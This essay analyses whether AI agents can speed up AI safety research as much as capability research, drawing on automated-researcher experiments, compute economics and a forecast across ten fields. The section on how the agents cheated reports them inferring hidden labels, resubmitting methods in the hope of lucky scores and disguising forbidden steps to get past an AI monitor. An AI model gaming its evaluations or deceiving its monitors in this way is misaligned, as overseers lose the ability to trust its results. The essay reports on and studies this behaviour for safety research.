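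Developers might also hope that an AI will learn good judgement from easier tasks. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the AI could become excellent at predicting their results and learn little about honesty. And to find out whether it had learned to design good experiments, the developers would have to grade those experiments, which people already couldn't do.

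Models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues consider this poor evidence, because people can judge writing fairly reliably, which lets them train an AI on it directly. They think a detailed theory of how training generalises might remove the need to grade the hard task, but no such theory exists yet.

Scalable oversight would improve the grading itself by breaking a hard question into easier ones. One of these might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the next real system. Experts could still disagree about that, so the method still requires judgement, but it helps if each smaller question is easier to answer than the original.

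Combining the answers is the harder part. In a debate between two AI systems, the disputed claim breaks down into a chain of deductive steps, so a judge can reject it by finding one bad step. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another, so its overall estimate can be wrong even if every study in it is correct. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing networks of these dependencies, which would help with the ones people know about. Another proposal is to have an AI distil a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check closely, which leaves fewer results to combine.

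A company could also protect itself by never letting its estimate of the risk fall below the chance that its main assumptions are wrong. In the ten-study example, people who knew about the 10% doubt would reach the correct answer of 9%. That estimate would be calibrated but not low, and more studies of the same kind would never make it low. The company would have to hold the new system back until it found evidence that didn't depend on the assumption.

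## Experiments with automated safety researchers

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have run two direct tests of whether AI agents can do useful safety research. In the first, published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to use a weak AI model to supervise a strong one. In the second, from August, agents trained models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour. Results on both problems can be scored numerically, so the tests cover the part of safety research where the symmetry objection should be strongest.

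### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak AI model stands in for the human teacher. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. Researchers try to use those labels to train a stronger model that outperforms its teacher.

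The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 60% of the time scores 0, one at 70% scores 0.5, and one at 80% scores 1.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the weak one had half a billion. The main task was to tell which of two chatbot replies was preferred. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that did not contain the correct labels. It could send predictions to a separate server and get back a score as often as it liked. The agents shared findings and code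 through a forum.

Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model use. The budgets were similar, since two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour. However, the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

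Some of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One that scored 0.75 compares the strong model's internal representations of the examples. A label is more likely to be right if examples with similar representations have the same label. The method keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match those of similar examples, and trains on that half.

The agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a little under three times the human score. Giving them a fixed workflow also made them do worse, because they could no longer run a small experiment first to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

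The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance, because they had unlimited submissions and were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Their results on new problems are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code, which is still double the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

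Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the original task, but here the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely for the method to work. This was one attempt with one method, so it is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models. But the most impressive number in the study comes from small models on a single dataset.

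### Training away ten kinds of bad behaviour

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, is closer to how an AI company makes a model safer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce one bad behaviour at a time in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, power seeking, revealing private information and hiding uncertainty.

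Each run went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents read the guide and the results so far, searched the web, and each chose a method to try.
3. Each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before it had any results, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards.
4. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
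5. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
6. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the behaviour and on three tests of general ability.
7. The agent posted its result and code for the others to see, then began again in a fresh session with a file of notes on what it had tried.

The run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if scores stopped improving.

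The score is the share of safety headroom that training closes, where headroom is the distance from the model's starting score to a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.4 out of 1 and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half of the headroom. The program combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another gets 40%, and a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero.

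According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the behaviour. They also worked on tests the agents had not seen. For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods also reduced nearly all of the behaviours in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. The methods still worked when applied to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

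This success depended on several good benchmarks for each behaviour. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, their method did not carry over to other tests. People had chosen the benchmarks and read about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each to check that it measured the intended behaviour. Wen and colleagues reached a similar view in April. They think the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them.

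The methods also made models worse at following instructions, which the headline results understate. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly damaged general ability, and with a few hundred test questions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to trigger a rejection, but it is unlikely that all ten happened by chance. A company might well refuse to release a model that had become that much worse at doing what its users ask.

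### The comparison with 28 safety researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people to propose training methods for seven of the ten behaviours. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then ran. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

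The result for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the headroom and people closed 20%, makes the difference look larger than it was. The 20% is the average of all the human ideas, whereas the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human one, the agents' method is only 20% better.

The people also had no chance to test an idea, see it fail and fix it, which is most of what the agents did. The strict scoring added to this disadvantage. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Choosing the best of about 150 attempts also overstates the agents' result, because the top score is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

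Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. That reading is fair, because the result shows that agents can produce working methods cheaply once someone has decided how to measure success. It does not show that agents are better safety researchers than people.

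Starting from human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents began from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the scores were about the same. Giving each of five agents a different human idea made no difference, although different starting points had helped a great deal in April. The later agents ran on a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, either of which might explain the change. Because of the survey, both sets of runs drew on decades of published human research, so the test shows only that one more human idea added little to that research.

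The final experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

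A weaker model therefore got about nine tenths as far as the company's full process on this measure. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the same Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covers only the ten behaviours in the study. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would normally want to do.

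### How the agents cheated

The agents in both studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

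Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using such tricks.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in August (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark while trying to avoid the monitor's attention. In eight, it disguised a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that the reviewer would approve the method. Some cases fall into two of these groups. One agent planned to copy the way a sycophancy benchmark inserts a false belief into a question, and to vary the wording so that it could defend this as a generic pattern.

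None of the disguised methods ranked near the top, and no method that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating. But they found the cheating largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and the monitor that looked for it was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, and warns that this may not hold for future models.

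Agents also cheat on capability tasks. In earlier experiments on training efficiency by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents exploited the rules for repeated runs to pass a statistical test, and the company had to redesign the experiment to stop them.

### The nearest capability experiments

The closest match on the capability side is an experiment by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, on post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 started with the same 4-billion-parameter model that served as the strong student in April. Their job was to raise its average score across six abilities: maths, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and acting over several steps.

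The agents worked for 104 hours at a cost of about $11,800, most of it for chips. On tests that the agents did not know existed, the model's average score rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The version that the model's maker had trained to follow instructions scored 47.9. The agents' version was weaker than that one at maths and logic but made up for it in multi-step action. The maker's reasoning model scored much higher than both, at 63.0.

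Agents have improved quickly at this sort of work. In March, *PostTrainBench* (2026) found that the best agent averaged 23.2% on its benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the official versions of the models. The two experiments set different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but within seven months agents went from less than half the official score in one to matching it in the other.

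These results look similar to the safety results. Sonnet 5 got nine tenths of the way to Anthropic's own alignment result, and the Opus 5.5 agents matched one of the maker's releases and closed 72% of the gap to its best one. Sonnet 5 is the weaker researcher, but it had a head start because the model it was working on had already received some alignment training.

Opus 4.8, which did the safety research for Chen and colleagues, was also tested on capability research, so its results in the two fields can be compared. The test was based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as efficiently as possible. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had cut the number of training steps from a human best of 2,990 to 2,930, after about 10,000 training runs. In August, the company's *Measuring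 Autonomous AI Research* described a harder version, in which 18 models had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record had fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of that gap, and Opus 4.8 closed 39%.

Opus 4.8 beat the best human ideas on all seven safety problems but got less than halfway to the best human result on a capability problem. The human results aren't comparable, so this difference doesn't show that AI is better at safety research. The speedrun record came from many rounds of improvement by contributors who could test their ideas, while the safety researchers had one attempt and couldn't test theirs.

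METR (2026) gets around this by comparing people and agents at equal cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become better value than agents. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the speedrun and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six agents on the problem and found horizons between zero and $3,000. Agents beat people on small budgets, but they soon ran out of useful ideas, and spending more did not help much. The apparent gains from the two oldest models were just noise and vanished when METR tested them again.

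The table puts the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | Field | Agents' model | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Safety | Opus 4.6 | Two people tuning known methods for a week | 0.97 for agents, 0.23 for people |
| Chen and colleagues | Safety | Opus 4.8 | Untested ideas from 28 researchers | Agents ahead on all seven behaviours |
| Chen and colleagues | Safety | Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's full alignment training | 65% for the agent, 72% for Anthropic |
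| Zhou and colleagues | Capability | Opus 5.5 | The maker's instruction-following release | 48.2 for agents, 47.9 for the maker |
| Prime Intellect | Capability | Opus 4.8 | The human speedrun record | 39% of the gap closed |
| METR | Capability | Six models, including Opus 4.8 | Human work of equal cost | Agents ahead up to $3,000 at most |

Eight hours of a safety researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200. METR found that the better agents could beat people at capability research on budgets in that range, so Opus 4.8's win over the 28 researchers is roughly what we would expect if it were equally useful in both fields. The comparison is crude because a better deception score can't be converted into a faster training run, but it is fairer than comparing an idea from one afternoon with a long-standing record.

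The April result is harder to fit into this pattern, because an older model beat people by a wide margin on a budget of about $17,000. Part of the margin may come from the unlimited submissions. The rest may come from easy improvements that were still available because people had done little work on that problem. METR, by contrast, deliberately chose a problem that experts had worked on for a long time. Neither explanation implies that agents are worse at safety research when there is a good way to score it.

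Agents also seem to have much the same strengths and weaknesses in both fields. They experiment quickly and tirelessly but mostly rework known methods. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used a single published technique. All four agents in Athanor built on the same public dataset within an hour of starting, and they seldom checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This fits Cotton-Barratt's view that empirical alignment research needs much the same abilities as capability research.

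The sample of safety problems is far from representative, though. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public benchmarks, partly to avoid the kind of errors that no benchmark would reveal, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes. They expect even this kind of work to slow down. Their experiments took half an hour each, but the failures of more capable models may appear only in tasks that last for days. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. In the two-equation model, that would be a γ below 1.

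### Speed-ups that researchers report

Experiments with fully automated researchers leave out the more common case, in which a person uses AI to work faster. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher describes how hard this speedup is to predict. The researcher's team works on parameter decomposition, a way of breaking a neural network into simpler parts that people can understand. Much of the work had been a cycle of running many small variations of an experiment, looking at the results and deciding what to vary next.

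The researcher estimated that better tools alone, with no improvement in the AI models, could make this work three to five times as fast as a year earlier. Agents would run the variations and people would review a shortlist of results. Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the results were harder to interpret, and more of the work was thinking about which variation made sense.

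Only some of this counts against the symmetry objection. Capability researchers also wait longer for results when they move to larger models, but they can still use benchmark scores to measure progress, whereas this team's measures became less clear. The researcher had also expected parameter decomposition to speed up less than most safety work because it is more conceptual.

The change of scale also matters for the Anthropic studies, because most of their results come from models with a few billion parameters. The method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar problem, since a signal that was clear on the small model was too weak on the large one.

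Surveys give lower figures than many individual anecdotes. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if people use some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because AI helps less with their work, which is largely evaluating AI systems for danger, or because they are more cautious about such claims. METR treats its staff's lower estimates as a reason to doubt that the true effect is as large as respondents say.

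METR (2026) analysed coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that AI made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The true gain in productivity must be smaller, because people choose to use AI where it helps most, and often for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

On the capability side, Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about four times in the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview. METR mentions this figure alongside a survey estimate of about two, and notes that both sources urge great caution. The gap between the two figures can't be taken as the difference between safety and capability research, because the surveys had different respondents and questions, and Anthropic's staff had a model that most others could not use.

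*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives a reason to expect safety researchers' gains to level off. Africa, an alignment researcher, thinks that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of research, but that execution isn't the main bottleneck. It is harder to turn a vague worry about AI into a precise question and judge whether the question still captures the worry. AI can suggest ways to do this, but Africa doubted in March 2026 that it would be able to replace human judgement within 18 months. If so, automating execution makes experienced researchers with good judgement more valuable, and funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments.

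In both Anthropic studies, people chose how to represent the safety problem before the agents began work on the remaining questions. They decided that a weak model teaching a strong one was a useful stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI, and that particular benchmarks measured deception.

### Testing both fields with one model

No published study has measured how good one model is at both safety and capability research across a large set of matched tasks, but two studies have done part of this.

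Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 for both papers in their experiment on open-ended research, with the same time limit and budget. The question about personas came from researchers at AISI and is close to safety research, because it bears on how far developers can control a model's character. The question about detecting unfamiliar data was general machine learning. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The personas paper also scored higher on originality (3 versus 2, out of 4) but lower on clarity (1 versus 2).

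We can't conclude anything from these differences, because there was only one paper from each field and a different expert graded each. The two agents failed in much the same ways, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One of the personas agent's findings interested its reviewer, Africa. Training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, although training on harmful answers can. But Africa also called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

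The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) has a better design for comparing the fields, but it measures whether a model sabotages safety research, not the quality of the model's work. It places the model in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and gives it matched tasks, some with a safety purpose and some with an ordinary one, such as improving performance at maths. A test of research quality could use the same kind of matching.

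Even a perfect comparison with one model would settle only part of the question. It could reveal a lower yield q for safety labour in the two-equation model, but measuring the pass-through exponent γ requires at least two models, because γ depends on how the comparison changes as models improve. If a new model makes automated capability research four times as productive and automated safety research three times, then

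γ = ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.79

If safety and capability research both become four times as productive, γ is 1, even if safety research started far behind. Prime Intellect's results already provide the capability half of such a series, since they cover 18 models on one problem. The Anthropic studies can't provide the safety half because they used different models on different problems. Rerunning the August experiment with the same 18 models would be a straightforward way to get it.

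That would measure γ only for research that can be scored well. For open-ended work, someone would have to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues for every important new model, with many more questions from each field. With 20 questions per field and up to $3,000 of model use per question, a round would cost at most $120,000 plus the cost of chips, which is little for an AI company. It would be harder to find 40 experts with unpublished answers to suitable questions and several days to spare for grading.

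## Compute limits and the balance across research fields

Adding automated researchers doesn't add chips. Unlike poor verification or undetected errors, this limit may favour safety research, because capability research seems to use far more computing power.

### What extra labour adds when compute is fixed

Suppose a team's labour L and its computing power both start at 1, and only labour grows. A simple formula for the team's research output R is

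R = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a))

where a is labour's weight. With a = 0.3, a project at first spends 30% of its time on researchers' work and 70% waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Extra labour shortens only the first part. This is Amdahl's law again, with chips instead of people as the slow part.

Ten times the labour multiplies output by 1.37 if labour's weight a is 0.3 and by 2.70 if a is 0.7. Even unlimited labour can't multiply output by more than 1/(1 − a), which is 1.43 in the first case and 3.33 in the second. If a is 0.3 for capability research and 0.7 for safety research, the tenfold increase speeds up safety research almost twice as much as capability research, and the pass-through exponent γ is well above 1.

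The formula overstates the gains in both fields because AI labour also needs chips. If the company moves a fifth of its experiment chips to running agents, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by only 1.10 when a = 0.3 and by 2.25 when a = 0.7. The compute-heavy team loses nearly three quarters of its gain, and the other team loses about a quarter.

But compute does not stay fixed for long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. If both teams in the example get twice the computing power along with ten times the labour, the compute-heavy team's output rises to 2.63 and the safety team's to 4.55. Safety's relative advantage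 shrinks from 1.97 to 1.73 because the compute-heavy team benefits more from the extra chips.

How a company divides its chips also matters more when labour is abundant. Suppose it doubles safety research's share from 5% to 10%. Before any AI labour arrives, this raises safety output by 18%. After a tenfold increase in labour, it raises safety output by 68%, while capability research loses only about 5% of its output. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* warns that automated safety work will need support inside the company when compute is in especially high demand, and that securing this support will probably take a lot of preparation.

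### Whether capability research needs chips more

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, raised this possibility in the discussion of Dickens's essay. Capability research needs a lot of computing power, whereas much current safety research does not. Josh You couldn't think of any safety work whose experiments come close to the scale of training a frontier model, but he didn't claim to be well informed about the field's needs. Safety research could therefore speed up a lot even if a company gives most of its resources to capabilities. Greenblatt likewise suggests that capability research uses more compute per researcher, so extra capability researchers run short of it sooner.

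Spending figures support the first half of this argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error and don't separate safety from capabilities. But they show that final runs use a minority of the compute, so a company can't free many chips for new researchers by training fewer final models.

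Labour's weight can be estimated roughly from spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. For labour, that percentage is a in the formula above when L = 1. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. That would put a near 0.33 for AI research as a whole, and so for capability research, which makes up most of it.

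No comparable figure exists for safety research. If a company spends twice as much on research compute as on staff, and its safety teams have 10% of the staff and 5% of the compute, labour makes up half of safety spending, giving it a weight of 0.5. But that weight would reflect only what managers give safety teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team used little compute because managers turned down its requests. A team in that position will appear to need little compute, but it will gain little from a thousand new agents that also have no compute for their experiments.

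Dickens replied that AI companies say safety work needs frontier models too. Much of it does, but the amount of compute it needs varies. Probing a finished model for deception requires access to the model and enough chips to run it, which is far less compute than the experiments behind a new model use. Testing whether a new training method keeps a frontier model honest may require repeating a compute-intensive part of its training, so it may not use much less compute than those experiments.

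Wen and colleagues' agents found a method on small models that then failed on Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's safety and security tests took up a large amount of compute in the summer of 2026. Both suggest that Dickens is at least partly right. Safety research may need more compute as its methods get closer to use.

Safety researchers have a further advantage where small models are good enough. By Lermen's figures, better algorithms would, in two years, let a safety team use the same chips to run about eight times as many experiments on models as capable as today's. A capability team whose experiments have to stay near the frontier doesn't get this benefit, because the same algorithms let the company train a bigger frontier model, and the experiments grow with it.

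All of this assumes that safety research is limited by labour. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research is limited by AI capability and will become more productive as AI improves. If safety researchers mostly lack good ways to tell whether they are right, AI labour could help them little even if they have plenty of spare chips.

### How well labour can replace computing power

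Researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. At σ = 0, labour and compute are useful only in a fixed proportion, so extra labour without extra compute adds nothing. At σ = 1 or above, extra labour can raise output without limit even if compute is fixed. The formula above has σ = 0.5.

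The table shows how much output rises with ten times the labour and no extra compute, with the ceiling for unlimited labour in brackets.

| σ | Labour's weight 0.3 | Labour's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| 0.5 | 1.37 (1.43) | 2.70 (3.33) |
| 0.7 | 1.63 (2.30) | 3.85 (16.6) |
| 1 | 2.00 (none) | 5.01 (none) |
| 2.58 | 2.92 (none) | 6.57 (none) |

The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), produced estimates at both extremes. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One estimate, based on how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to people, was a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

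They then assumed that researchers need a number of experiments near the size of the latest models, rather than a quantity of raw compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper over the decade, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout, which in the first version means they bought more of it as it became cheaper. In the second version, they kept paying for frontier-sized experiments despite the rising price, presumably because their staff couldn't do without them.

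One point in favour of the second version is that taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But there were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much, since their assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant for ten years. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest that work other than final training runs used about nine times as much compute as those runs. The definitions differ, but the gap between one third and nine times shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about this ratio.

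Whitfill and Wu later wrote a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues in which they call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If companies asked their safety and capability managers separately, they could compare how much each kind of work depends on researchers and on compute, which is the comparison needed to assess the symmetry objection.

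In the meantime, people borrow estimates from other fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and gave a σ of about 0.7 from American manufacturing as an example. There is no particular reason to expect a similar σ in AI research.

Past discoveries also give mixed evidence about how much computing power research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) that developers used in two leading open models. Half would still have been possible if no one could have used more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This suggests that clever researchers can discover a lot with few chips, though the compute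 used for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year.

Counting all innovations equally may hide how much those that need a lot of compute matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help much more at large scale than at small scale, so much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme version of this effect, in which better algorithms stop improving capability until the company has enough training compute to exploit them.

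GovAI considers the evidence mixed and lists several ways around the compute limit. Researchers might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, design experiments that use less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. If automated capability researchers are good at these things, they will loosen a limit that constrains capability research more than safety research. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as others ease.

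This uncertainty about σ greatly affects whether AI research can accelerate without more chips, but it has less effect on the balance between the two fields. In every row of the table except the first, the field with the larger labour weight gains roughly twice as much as the other from a tenfold increase in labour. So safety's advantage doesn't require a particular σ, as long as labour can replace compute to some extent in both fields and safety research has the larger labour weight.

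### A forecast for ten research fields

How does an advantage in compute compare with a disadvantage in verification? *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a 2026 forecast, puts both on one scale. It asks in what order ten fields of AI research will become ten times as fast as they are today because of AI. Five of the fields are safety research:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside models
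- alignment theory
- scalable oversight
- AI control, which aims to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned
- tests for dangerous capabilities

The other five are capability research: pretraining, post-training, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and the efficiency of training and running models.

The author scored each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for fields that AI should speed up more easily. The author based these scores on skimming papers and reading AI-written reports about the daily work in each field. For two of the factors, the author also counted papers on Google Scholar and had a small AI model rate ten papers per field. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then scored each field on the same factors. In the final score for each factor, the author's score has a weight of five eighths and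 the three models' scores together have a weight of three eighths. A field's overall score is a weighted average of its seven factor scores.

Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Agent scaffolding scores highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. Four of the five capability fields score higher than every safety field. The fifth, pretraining, scores 5.37 because it needs so much compute, which puts it below interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. The author concludes that most capability fields will reach the tenfold speed-up before safety research does.

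Each factor's contribution to the gap can be calculated from the published scores. It is the difference between the factor's two average scores, multiplied by its weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Freedom from compute limits | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
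| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

The author says feedback is the main reason to expect capability research to speed up first. Feedback contributes more than any other factor to the gap between capability and safety research, but safety's lead on compute has the same weight and cancels nearly all of that contribution, so together the two add only 0.13. More than four fifths of the gap comes from routine engineering, scheming and commercial incentive.

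Two of those three factors, scheming and company incentives, don't really reflect how hard the research is. The scheming factor applies only if the AI systems are scheming, and a company can change its incentives or override them. Removing both factors reduces the gap to 0.66, and removing the engineering factor as well reduces it to 0.30. That is very small for scores based on one person's judgement and three chatbots' answers.

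Compute alone still doesn't close the gap between safety and capability research. Its weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to do that, which would make it more than twice as important as feedback. Without compute, however, the gap would have been 3.2, so including it removes more than half of capability research's lead.

The near-cancellation also depends on adding the scores, which lets a strength in one factor make up for a weakness in another. In real research, strengths often can't compensate in this way. Alignment theory scores a perfect 10 for compute, because it needs hardly any, and 1.4 for feedback, but needing little compute doesn't help theorists tell whether an idea is right.

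Every safety field in the forecast scores lower on feedback than on compute, while the reverse is true of every capability field. If the lower of the two scores sets a field's pace, safety averages 3.4 and capability research 4.5, a gap of 1.0. Averaging the two scores instead gives a gap of 0.2. On the first assumption, poor feedback holds back safety research more than scarce compute holds back capability research, although the scale is too crude to measure by how much.

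### Weaknesses of the forecast

The author spent about a week on the forecast, calls the model highly uncertain and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The results depend on weights the author chose by judgement. They also give only the order in which the fields would speed up, so a gap of 1.24 could mean a delay of a few weeks or several years. An advance in AI might speed up all ten fields almost at once, in which case the order would hardly matter.

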